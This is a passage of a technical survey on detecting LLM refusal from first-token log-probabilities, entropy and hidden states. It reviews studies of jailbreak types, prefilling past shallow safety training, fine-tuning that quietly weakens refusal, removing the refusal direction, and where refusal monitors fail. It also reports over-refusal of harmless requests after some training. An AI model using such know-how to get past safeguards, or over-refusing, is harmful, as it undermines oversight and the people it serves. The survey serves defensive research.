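Some researchers compare refusal words with compliance words instead of with the rest of the vocabulary. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight refusal tokens, including "Sorry" and "cannot", and eight compliance tokens, including "Sure" and "Step". In the three-token example, the log of the ratio of the probabilities of "I" and "Sure" is 4 − 1 = 3. Both lists contain very common words ("I" on one, "To" on the other), so a difference between them could have little to do with refusal. The paper therefore repeats its measurements with 16 pairs of random word lists of the same sizes. If the random lists gave equally large effects, the real ones would not be measuring refusal in particular. This check takes little compute and would be worth running with any refusal score.

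The first-token score requires only the log-probabilities of the tokens in R, because the probabilities of all other tokens add up to 1 − P_R. If an interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens and the refusal token is not among them, its probability is at most that of the twentieth. If the twentieth has a probability of 0.001, a score based on one refusal token is at most −6.9. The user therefore gets exact values for high scores but only an upper limit for low ones.

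### Why the opening carries so much

The score works as well as it does partly because of how developers have trained models to be safe. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared Gemma and Llama 2 models with and without safety training, and found that the training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. Such a small change can be enough to produce refusals because a text predictor tends to continue whatever it has begun. Once an answer opens with "I can't", the rest of the refusal follows with little further change to the model.

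If safety training mostly affects the opening of a response, refusal is easier to observe there, but someone who gets the model past the opening will meet little resistance afterwards. The score has a similar limit, because it measures how the model is likely to begin, not what it would do after a different beginning. Qi and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning method that protects the probabilities at these early positions.

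Shallow safety results from particular training methods, and others suppress unsafe answers more strongly at later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training had suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models with a standard method and 9.0 with the paper's own method, which also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the first words of the answer. A first-token score would miss more of the safety behaviour in a model trained with the paper's method.

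Developers can also train a model to signal refusal explicitly. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to begin every refusal with one special token and every other answer with another. Developers can then use the probability of the refusal token as a score, and adjust how often the model refuses by changing the threshold for refusal. The model has to learn the link between the token and the behaviour, so it can still produce the refusal token and then answer anyway.

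### How well the score predicts refusal

Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the basic observation on Llama 3 8B in *SDialog*, which presents a software toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems. On harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token. On harmless requests, the most likely first token, "Here", averaged only 0.26, so "I" must have averaged less. The gap is large, but the requests were all either plainly harmful or plainly harmless.

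The original experiments are also a poor guide to how often the score is wrong, because Arditi and colleagues used it to filter their validation and test data. They dropped harmful instructions that scored below 0 and harmless ones that scored above 0. This made sense for studying how refusal works inside a model, but it removed the harmful requests that the model seemed ready to answer, which are the ones an auditor would most like to know about.

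*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) provides a harder test. Habibi and colleagues collected answers from Llama 3.2 3B to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and used the full text of each answer to label it as a refusal or not. The model answered 37.3 per cent of the harmful prompts, so a score that only separated harmful prompts from harmless ones would often be wrong about refusal. As their score, they used the log-probability of "I can't", adding together the versions with a straight and a curly apostrophe. The phrase accounts for about 88 per cent of the refusals, but the score reached an AUROC of only 0.764 on a balanced sample.

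The AUROC of 0.764 is lower than the coverage would suggest, since a detector that flagged 88 per cent of refusals and no other answers would score 0.94. Habibi and colleagues remark that the log-probabilities were low even for prompts the model refused, and the boundary they fitted between refusal and compliance was around −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion. If "I can't" begins most refusals, it should be fairly likely just before the model writes it. The low AUROC may therefore reflect how they computed the score as much as the limits of the phrase, which certainly misses refusals worded differently.

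A classifier can avoid relying on particular words by using the whole first-token distribution. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) did this in *Do Stop Me Now* for about 3,000 chats, including harmful requests, ordinary requests, greetings and thanks. They gave each chat the most common class among the three chats with the most similar log-probabilities. For refusals, the F1 score, which penalises missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.997 and 0.999 in five open models. With only the 20 most likely tokens, it was still 0.995 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.987 for GPT-4o.

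These figures are much better than Habibi and colleagues' 0.764, but they come from an easier task. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled a chat as a refusal if its last message came from a collection of harmful prompts or from a conversation built around one, whether or not the model refused. The classifier could therefore succeed by recognising harmful prompts, or just their style, since the ordinary requests came from a different collection with a different style.

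Some of their errors involved requests such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese", with no sentence below. These landed close to the refusals because the models had to explain that they couldn't help. In another test, a system prompt that forbade the models to give a recipe for Black Forest cake moved their first-token probabilities towards those of refusals. The opening of an answer evidently indicates that the model is about to decline, but not whether the reason is safety, missing information or an operator's instruction.

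The format of the question can also suppress the refusal signal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines this on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. When a model has to answer with a letter, the letters take up probability that could otherwise go to "I" or "Sorry", so a low refusal score on such a test is no evidence that the model would answer the same question in its own words.

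### Near-refusals that the text does not show

The strongest argument for having log-probabilities is that they can reveal a refusal that almost happened. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Safety Offset Learning*, which studied why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. They rewrote harmless instructions so that a safety-trained model would be more likely to refuse them, then fine-tuned the model to give the original, harmless answers. This weakened its refusal of harmful requests. On a scale from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit harmful help, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.82 on one benchmark after this training, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary examples from the same source. A content filter had flagged none of the rewritten examples.

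Before the fine-tuning, the model had refused 34.2 per cent of the rewritten instructions. Its answers to the other 658 contained none of the phrases on a standard list of refusals. For these, Wang and colleagues calculated how likely the model would have been to write "I can't fulfill that request." instead. To score a sentence that a model did not write, one feeds it in as though the model had written it and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

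ln P(r | x) = Σₜ ln p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and rₜ is token t of the sentence, which has seven tokens. The table gives the average log-probabilities and the corresponding probabilities.

| Text scored | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −11.6 (1 in 111,000) | −1.4 (1 in 4) |
| "I can't" | −22.3 (1 in 4.6 billion) | −5.9 (1 in 360) |
| "I can't fulfill that request." | −24.5 (1 in 44 billion) | −8.4 (1 in 4,300) |

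The full sentence became about ten million times likelier, and its probability rose for 99.7 per cent of the prompts. None of this was visible in the answers. In absolute terms, however, one in 4,300 is still very unlikely. (An average of log-probabilities corresponds to a geometric mean, so the ordinary average could be a good deal higher if a few of the prompts came close to a refusal.)

Most of the increase, 10.2 of 16.1 units, comes from "I", which Wang and colleagues note is not specific to refusal. Another 6.1 units come from "can't" after "I", while the remaining words of the sentence became slightly less likely. Even on the rewritten prompts, an answer that started with "I" would typically continue with "can't" only about once in 90 times.

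The probability of a single fixed sentence also leaves out other refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". The probability of a refusal is the sum over all such answers. Once the model had written "I can't" in response to a rewritten prompt, it would have completed the fixed sentence only about 8 per cent of the time. One in 4,300 is therefore a lower limit on the chance of a refusal.

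Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how far such a figure can fall below the real refusal rate. For each of 100 harmless instructions, they chose four rewrites with progressively higher probabilities for the fixed sentence. They report the negative of the average log-probability per token. The second column shows the sentence's typical probability, calculated by multiplying the average log-probability by the sentence's seven tokens and converting the result to a probability.

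| Minus log-probability per token | Typical probability of the sentence | Prompts refused | Harmfulness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 0.02% | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 0.2% | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 1.7% | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 16% | 88% | 2.03 |

The percentages are in the right order but are far too low as estimates of how often the model refuses. At a level where the model refused about half the prompts, this sentence typically had a probability of less than 2 per cent. The 658 prompts without a visible refusal averaged 1.20 per token, close to the value in the top row.

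This experiment is also better evidence than the ten-millionfold increase. Wang and colleagues searched for rewrites that raised the probability of this exact sentence, so the increase alone shows only that the search worked. A fairer test would score refusals that the search had not targeted. The rise in actual refusals from 6 to 88 per cent does not depend on the sentence's exact wording, and it suggests that the search made the model more likely to refuse in general.

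Knowing how inclined a model is to refuse isn't enough to predict what fine-tuning will do. In a separate test, the model refused 94 per cent of one set of training prompts and 91 per cent of another. It failed to refuse 5 per cent of harmful requests when trained on the first set and 69 per cent when trained on the second. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a superficial cue in the first set that let the model learn when to answer without becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

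To repeat the sentence measurement, an outsider would need an interface that returns log-probabilities for user-supplied text or lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer. The usual list of most likely first tokens would have shown that "I" became more likely on the rewritten prompts, but not what would have come after it.

### Following refusal through the answer

A model may begin to comply and then turn back, or begin to refuse and then comply. The method that Park and colleagues call Temporal Logit Observability tracks the balance between the two throughout the answer. It uses 26 refusal phrases and 21 compliance phrases, broken up into tokens. At each step t it averages the ten highest logits on each list and takes the difference:

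Sₜ = μ_compliance(t) − μ_refusal(t)

A positive margin favours compliance and a negative margin favours refusal, the reverse of Arditi and colleagues' score. With one word on each list, the three-token example gives a margin of 1 − 4 = −3. The calculation works equally well with log-probabilities.

Park and colleagues applied this to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and three types of jailbreak. One type builds up a misleading context over several turns, one adds an automatically optimised string to the request, and one places the request inside a fictional scenario. They tested each of the 12 combinations of model and jailbreak on 60 harmful requests. Another model, Llama Guard 3, classified 285 of the 720 attempts (39.6 per cent) as successful.

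The average margin over the first five tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.771. The time at which the margin first turned negative did slightly better, at 0.784, but this can happen long after the fifth token, and in one successful attack it took 42 tokens. A simple check for refusal keywords did nearly as well, at 0.748, so the margin's main advantage is that it is available early.

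These figures pool all 12 combinations, which makes the task easier because a signal can do well just by distinguishing models that usually fail from models that usually resist attacks. Averaged over the separate combinations, the five-token margin scores 0.717 and the keyword check 0.702, while the time of the first negative margin drops to 0.679. Scores vary widely between combinations. Against the optimised strings, the five-token margin reached 0.964 in Llama, where only five attacks succeeded, and 0.550 in Qwen, where 46 did.

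The labels are uncertain as well. Two of the researchers hand-labelled 240 answers, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. Llama Guard matched their label on 102 of the 132 answers they considered clear.

#### Attacks that succeed equally often

Park and colleagues mainly wanted to distinguish attacks that succeed equally often but work differently. Raw margins vary too much between models to be useful for this. Before the first token of the answer, the average margin under the multi-turn attack was 1.5 in Llama and 12.0 in Qwen. It was positive in all 12 combinations, even where 95 per cent of attacks failed. Averaging ten logits may partly explain this, since a large rise in one refusal word's logit then moves the margin by only a tenth as much.

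They therefore rescaled the margin within each combination, so that 0 is the average for all the harmful requests and 1 the average for harmless requests in the same attack format:

RP = (M_success − M_harmful) / (M_benign − M_harmful)

The fictional scenario succeeded at similar rates in the two models, 55.0 per cent in Llama and 58.3 per cent in Qwen, but the token probabilities during the successful attacks differed. The average position during the answer was 0.84 in Llama and 0.31 in Qwen. Llama's probabilities were therefore close to those for a harmless request, while Qwen's stayed closer to those for harmful requests in general.

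The comparison is uncertain, however, because Qwen's displacement from zero was not statistically significant. The same was true of five of the 12 combinations. The scale is part of the problem. Its harmful average includes the successful attacks, so the numerator equals (1 − success rate) × (M_success − M_failed) and shrinks as attacks succeed more often. The method is therefore least informative about attacks that nearly always work.

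#### Agreement with hidden states

Park and colleagues compared the margin with the model's hidden states. Halfway through the network, they took the direction from the average harmless hidden state to the average harmful one, and measured how far the hidden states moved along it as the model wrote its answer. If both signals track refusal, the margin should fall as the hidden states move towards the harmful side. The correlation had the expected sign in 10 of the 12 combinations.

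That is a lenient standard. The correlations were strong in Llama, at about −0.70 to −0.79, but ranged from −0.14 to −0.46 in Mistral and Gemma, and had the wrong sign in Qwen for two of the three attacks. The direction also contrasts harmful with harmless prompts rather than refusals with compliant answers, so it may partly track harmfulness, which other experiments have found models represent separately from refusal.

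Over the first five tokens, a classifier trained on Qwen's hidden states predicted whether an attack would succeed with an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.574 for the margin. Some of this gap may be due to the fixed English word list. The single direction reached only 0.588, so access to the hidden states was not enough without a trained classifier. When Park and colleagues trained a classifier on 13 features of how the margin changed over the whole answer, it reached 0.826 across all 720 attempts, compared with 0.784 for the best single feature.

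*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) helps explain why a signal in the middle of an answer might be weak. The researchers took the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through an answer. They then compared the hidden states at those tokens with the hidden states at the latest word of the answer. The states at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless answers much more clearly, and increasingly so as the answer grew longer. The inserted tokens return the model to the kind of position where it would normally begin an answer, whereas Park and colleagues' margin comes from ordinary words within the answer.

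#### Stopping an answer early

Park and colleagues also used the margin as a simple defence. If the margin has not become negative within the first five tokens, the system stops the answer and substitutes a refusal. This reduced the overall success rate of the attacks from 39.6 to 13.1 per cent.

The average obscures the rule's failure against the multi-turn attack, whose success rate did not change in any of the four models and stayed at 40 per cent in Qwen. For the other two types of attack together, the rate fell from 50.8 to 11.0 per cent, although the optimised strings' success rate against Mistral fell only from 56.7 to 53.3 per cent.

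The rule stopped none of the ordinary harmless requests, so by the rule's definition the margin must have become negative within five tokens in every answer. This is surprising, since there is no reason for a harmless answer to move towards refusal. A negative margin is therefore not necessarily a sign of refusal. Many of the compliance words, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", belong at the start of an answer, and their logits may fall simply because the text has moved past that point.

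When Park and colleagues put harmless requests into the format of the attacks, the rule wrongly stopped 46.0 per cent of them. A version that also used the margin before the first token lowered this to 12.6 per cent, but it reduced attack success by only 17.1 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for the original rule. The rule seems to respond to a request's format at least as much as to its content.

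#### Why the top 20 tokens are not enough

To test whether users of commercial models could compute the margin, Park and colleagues took 180 answers from Llama and kept only the most likely tokens at each step. With 20 tokens kept, only 2 to 3 per cent of the refusal tokens remained. The resulting margin had practically no correlation with the real one (between −0.12 and −0.01, depending on the attack) and had the same sign at only 52 to 58 per cent of steps. Even 200 tokens were not enough, as the correlation was 0.47 for the multi-turn attack and 0.39 for the fictional scenario, but 0.04 for the optimised strings.

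This is consistent with Kainan and Zychlinski's success with 20 tokens. They looked only at the start of the answer, where the usual openings of refusals and other replies are among the most likely tokens. Their classifier could also use any pattern there. In the middle of a sentence, the most likely tokens are those that continue the sentence, and "Sorry" is far down the list whatever the model is doing.

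### Reasoning models

All these methods assume that the answer starts directly after the prompt. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before they answer. Their first token therefore belongs to the reasoning, where a refusal may not appear yet.

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two such models, a Llama and a Qwen model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority of responses opened with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. A refusal score at this position would therefore be low whether or not the model refused.

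The hidden states changed at the same point. Yang, Yu and colleagues took refusal directions from ordinary chat models and measured them in reasoning models of the same families. The refusal signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they processed the prompt, but it dropped sharply in the reasoning models at the first generated token. Because the directions came from chat models, which start refusing at this token, the drop may partly reflect that the reasoning models have not yet started their answers.

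Changing the first token can have a large effect on whether a model refuses, even though that token's usual probability reveals almost nothing about whether it will. When Yang, Yu and colleagues made the Llama-based model begin its reasoning with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", the rate of harmful answers fell from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent. In the smaller of the two Qwen-based models, it fell from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent.

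Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, investigated how much reasoning contributes to refusal. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 prompts, ranging from borderline to clearly harmful. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five final answers for each chain. A separate evaluator scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If a prompt had just two chains, one always leading to refusal and the other always to full compliance, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the prompt but 0 within each chain.

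Many prompts came close to this pattern, and fixing the chain of thought substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003. Other prompts led to refusal every time, so the reasoning does not always determine whether a model refuses.

Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended strongly on the chain of reasoning. To find where in the chain the outcome was determined, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times. In the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the first few sentences usually determined the outcome, and often the first sentence alone did. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was determined more gradually.

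Small differences in how the reasoning began could determine whether a model refused. For a request about identity theft, the Llama model refused in all 15 attempts when its reasoning began with the observation that someone was asking how to do it. When the reasoning began with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it, the average compliance score was 0.98. A Qwen model trained on the same source showed a similar gap, with scores of 0.13 and 1.00. But another opening that also began with trying to figure it out scored only 0.18 in the Llama model, so an observer could not apply a simple rule to the text. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these prompts because their outcomes varied, so most prompts are probably less sensitive.

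Refusal was also harder to isolate in the hidden states. Removing a single direction made all four models comply with harmful requests more often, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered the four models' results on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent.

Skipping the reasoning can recover the first-token signal. Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty chain of thought, and their classifier then reached an F1 of 0.999 for refusals in both reasoning models they tested. But this measures how the model would begin an answer without thinking, which may differ from what it does after thinking.

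The alternative is to compute the score at the first token of the final answer, after the reasoning. As with answers to factual questions, the reasoning has often settled the outcome by then, so the score will tend to be extreme. It describes that chain, whereas an auditor usually wants to know how often the model refuses the prompt. That probability is an average over all the chains c that the model might write:

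P(refuse | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(refuse | x, c)

If half the model's chains of thought lead to refusal and half to compliance, the score after any one of them will still suggest near certainty. The auditor has to sample many chains to discover the split, however precise the log-probabilities are at the end of each one.

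## Refusals that entropy cannot tell from ordinary answers

A refusal score depends on a list of words that must suit both the model and the language. Entropy needs no list, so several researchers have tried it as a general safety signal. But entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability. In the three-token example, swapping the logits of "I" and "Sure" left the entropy unchanged but lowered the log-odds of starting with "I" from 2.69 to −3.02, so a model that was about to refuse was now about to comply.

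The full distribution does not share this weakness. Anyone who has the log-probabilities can see that "Sure" has taken the place of "I".

Entropy can still respond to refusal indirectly. Let P be the total probability of the tokens that begin refusals. The entropy of the first token then splits exactly into three parts:

H = h(P) + P·H_R + (1 − P)·H_C

Here h(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will begin with a refusal token. H_R is the entropy among the refusal tokens, and H_C is the entropy among the other tokens. In the example, "I" is the only refusal token, so H_R is 0 and the sum is 0.237 + 0 + 0.037 = 0.274.

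The first part is the same at a 95 per cent chance of refusal as at 5 per cent. H is close to H_R when the model is almost certain to refuse and close to H_C when it is almost certain to answer. Entropy at the first token can therefore distinguish confident refusals from confident answers only if the model has more ways to begin one than the other.

### Changing how refusals begin

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, came close to testing this while mainly studying why models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. In one version of the training data, every refusal opened with a stock statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave the reason. Another version kept only the reason. The table shows the average first-token entropy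 on harmful requests (AdvBench) and ordinary ones (AlpacaEval).

| Model | Stock statement, harmful | Stock statement, ordinary | Reason only, harmful | Reason only, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Both versions of Llama complied with 2 per cent of the AdvBench requests, and no version of any model complied with more than 4 per cent. Despite these similar refusal rates, entropy was far lower on harmful requests than on ordinary ones in the versions with the stock statement, but higher on harmful requests in all four models without it. A monitor that took low entropy as a sign of refusal would work on the versions with the statement, but would tend to flag ordinary answers instead of refusals on the versions without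 it.

A score based on refusal words would also be unreliable for the second group. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model trained on reasons alone began by calling this "highly illegal and dangerous", without saying "I" or "Sorry" first.

Kim and Kim also tried putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason. On harmless requests that look dangerous, Llama complied 71 per cent of the time after training on reasons alone, 39 per cent when the stock statement came first and 44 per cent when the thanks did. Most of the extra refusals therefore came from having a fixed opening, regardless of its wording. A model trained to open with the thanks should also have low first-token entropy on harmful requests, even though "Thank" does not signal a refusal.

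These figures also show that the training changed more than the opening words, since the models differ in which requests they treat as unsafe. On AdvBench, where the refusal rates are nearly equal, different wording is still the most likely explanation for the difference in entropy.

### Ordinary answers or harmful ones as the comparison

Most studies that find a link between entropy and refusal compare refusals with harmful answers. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, are more useful here because they include ordinary answers as well. Their system, SENTRY, looks for successful jailbreaks in the first ten tokens of an answer. It computes

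score = Σᵢ wᵢ · (−ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the token that the model wrote at step i. The weight wᵢ reflects how much the meaning of the sentence changes when one deletes that token, and the weights add up to 1. Strictly speaking this is not entropy, because it leaves out the tokens that the model did not write. It therefore needs only chosen-token log-probabilities. A score of 0.15 corresponds to a typical token probability of 86 per cent, and 0.44 to 64 per cent.

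The researchers gave each model 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful ones and 50 harmful ones with a jailbreak. The table shows the average score over the middle half of each group.

| Model | Harmless | Plainly harmful | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
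| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The Llama models refused at least 94 per cent of the plainly harmful requests and answered at least 94 per cent of the jailbreaks. In Llama 3 8B, the middle half of the scores runs from 0.06 to 0.15 for refusals, from 0.08 to 0.21 for harmless answers, and from 0.33 to 0.61 for jailbreaks. By this measure, refusals look much like harmless answers and quite unlike harmful ones. Much of the apparent conflict in the literature arises because studies compared refusals with different kinds of answers.

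How refusals compare with harmless answers also varies from model to model. Refusals scored far lower than harmless answers in Llama 2 and Falcon3, and somewhat higher in Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Falcon3 also refused all the jailbreaks, and its scores stayed low. Vicuna, which has had little safety training, answered most of the harmful requests with or without a jailbreak, and its scores barely differed between the groups.

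SENTRY recognises refusals by searching the text for refusal phrases, and uses the score only on the remaining answers. Its threshold is the level that a quarter of harmless answers exceed, so false alarms are frequent by design. In Llama 3 8B, it caught all 50 jailbreaks with a precision of 0.72, or about 19 false alarms among the other 100 prompts.

It is also unclear how much of the high score comes from harmful content. The jailbreaks used tricks such as inserting random words and asking the model to adopt a persona, and Rubenbauer and colleagues did not put harmless requests into the same format. Park and colleagues' early-stopping rule did badly on harmless requests in that format.

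#### Averages over the whole answer

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, averaged the entropy over every token of an answer. They made 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four models and found that safe responses had lower average entropy than harmful ones in every model, for example 0.477 against 1.161 in Llama 3.1 8B. Cohen's d (the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread) was 1.02 in that model, 0.58 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.94 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.83 in Qwen 2.5 7B. If the values were normally distributed with equal spread, these would correspond to AUROCs between about 0.66 and 0.76, which is modest for a detector.

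A threshold from one model would not carry over to another. Safe responses averaged 0.911 in Qwen 2.5 3B, almost twice the figure for Llama 3.1 8B and not far below the 1.016 for harmful responses in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Shen and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models "know" when to refuse. They also offer a simpler explanation, that safety training repeats a small set of refusal templates until their wording becomes highly predictable. Kim and Kim's results favour this second explanation, because removing the template removed the low first-token entropy while the refusals continued.

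First-token entropy and whole-answer averages can differ greatly for the same refusal. Suppose a model refuses in ten stock tokens with an average entropy of 0.05. If it adds forty tokens of explanation with an average entropy of 0.7, the average for the whole answer rises to 0.57, although the decision and the opening are the same. Whole-answer averages therefore depend partly on how long a model's refusals are.

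### Refusing for lack of knowledge

All these refusals were policy refusals, meaning the model refused because its training discourages that kind of answer, whether or not it could have given one. A model may also refuse because it lacks the information to answer. The distinction matters when interpreting entropy because, without refusing, a model that lacks the information would probably have to make something up, while one that refuses on policy might have given a fluent and correct answer.

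Mason and Anand, who proposed using entropy to catch fabrications, list refusals for lack of knowledge among its limitations. A model trained to decline unanswerable questions writes "I don't know" with low entropy, in the same range as confident correct answers. They did not measure this separately. They add that entropy will become worse at detecting dishonesty as models become more honest. This does not quite follow, because an overseer looking for fabrications wants to pass over both honest refusals and correct answers, so it does no harm if both have low entropy. The overlap would instead make it harder to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or to tell whether the model refused.

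Kazei (2026) examined such refusals in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. In the main experiment, Kazei put 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B. Some concerned well-known facts, some obscure ones, and some events after the model's training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and it refused 147. The average log-probability per token was about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for wrong answers and refusals combined. The two groups overlapped so much that this average was of little use for predicting whether a response was correct.

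Kazei describes the refusals as high-confidence text. As evidence, the paper lists the five most confident refusals, at −0.04 to −0.06 per token, next to the five most confident wrong answers, at −0.04 to −0.05. This shows that some refusals are as confident as any answer, but not how confident a typical refusal is, because the top five of any large group will look confident.

The labels add some uncertainty. One of the five refusals falsely stated that there was no United States Attorney General as of February 2025. One of the five wrong answers made a similar mistake, denying that Ridley Scott had made a sequel to *Gladiator*. Qwen3-1.7B had graded its own answers. A stricter grader, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search, counted 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers.

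#### What hidden states and opening words add

Hidden states separated the two groups better. Kazei trained probes on the state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. In the middle of the network the groups were still mixed along the main directions of variation, but by the last layer the refusals formed a separate cluster. The last-layer probe was right 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 82.0 per cent for the best classifier that saw only the question. The probe's advantage was 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B, which is too small to be reliable.

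It would be a mistake to conclude that the log-probabilities lack this information. The best probe for Qwen used the normalised final hidden state, so a user with enough first-token log-probabilities could compute the same score. (Gemma's best probe was at layer 19, where this doesn't follow.)

Qwen's probe was also largely detecting a word, "as". When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the unembedding matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of that word. Nearly all the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". In samples of 30 refusals, 30 wrong answers and 30 correct answers, all the refusals began with a token from a short list of such openings, as did three of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones. The first word is therefore a very good guide to whether this model refused, even though confidence averaged over the answer is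 a poor one.

Scoring a fixed sentence can also reveal something about why a model would refuse. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, trained LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images, to say when it did not know something. They then made it answer every question with "I don't know." The average log-probability per token was −0.63 for questions outside its knowledge and −0.76 for questions it had usually answered correctly before the training. The text was the same each time, so the difference must come from the questions.

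Over a sentence of about six tokens, that gap makes "I don't know." roughly twice as likely when the model lacks the answer. Before the training, the gap was smaller (−0.80 versus −0.88). Song and colleagues report only averages, so their results don't show how well the score would sort individual questions.

#### A blurred boundary between the two kinds

A refusal for lack of knowledge may have little to do with whether the model can answer correctly. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got 156 of them wrong. The model seems to have learned to refuse when a question mentions a recent date, which is closer to following a rule than to detecting its own uncertainty.

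Refusal rates differ between models. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5 per cent of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen refused about a third. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, Llama refused 62.9 per cent and Qwen 1.7 per cent. Kazei did not test whether the direction for these refusals is the same as the one Arditi and colleagues found for refusals of harmful requests.

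### The same prompt with and without a refusal

None of these studies does everything needed to isolate the effect of refusal on entropy. An experimenter would have to run one model on the same prompts with refusal switched on and then off, change nothing else, and record the entropy each time.

Kazei came closest to changing only whether the model refuses. The experiment added the refusal direction once, late in the network, to the hidden state of the last prompt token, then let Qwen write normally. On 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, adding a vector about 0.9 times as long as that hidden state raised the share of answers that opened like a refusal from 10 to 97 per cent. But only 30 per cent became actual refusals, because the model often wrote something like "As of 2024" and then answered anyway.

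When researchers pushed the other way on 30 refused questions, the model still refused five, answered 23 incorrectly and answered only two correctly. Removing the refusal therefore uncovered very little knowledge. By contrast, models typically comply with harmful requests when researchers remove the refusal direction. Researchers with access to activations can use this difference to tell the two kinds of refusal apart, which they cannot do from entropy.

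The results of these runs are refusal rates, not entropies. First-token entropy would be hard to interpret here anyway, because a strong enough push puts nearly all the probability on the refusal openings by itself. In a control experiment, Kazei made the model begin with a refusal opening without changing its hidden states, and again about a third of the answers became refusals. A better starting point would be to compare the entropy of the text after the opening in those answers and in the other two thirds, since both groups share the same model and opening.

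Kim and Kim did measure entropy on the same prompts, but in models that they had trained separately. Shen and colleagues provide indirect evidence from within a single model. They used low entropy as the reward in further training on 15,000 prompts, without labelling any answer as safe or unsafe. For each prompt the model wrote several answers, and the reward rᵢ of answer i was minus its average entropy. The training then used the standardised value

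Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the answers to that one prompt. If a strange prompt raised the entropy of all its answers equally, Aᵢ would not change, so the model could learn only from differences between answers to the same prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of jailbreaks that failed rose from 84.3 to 99.1 per cent. With random rewards it was 85.2 per cent, and with a reward for high entropy it fell to 72.1 per cent.

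This suggests that when a model sometimes refuses a harmful prompt and sometimes complies, the refusals tend to have lower entropy. But the reward cannot distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones, and as training continued, the model also began to refuse some harmless questions.

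## Harm signals in the middle layers that the output loses

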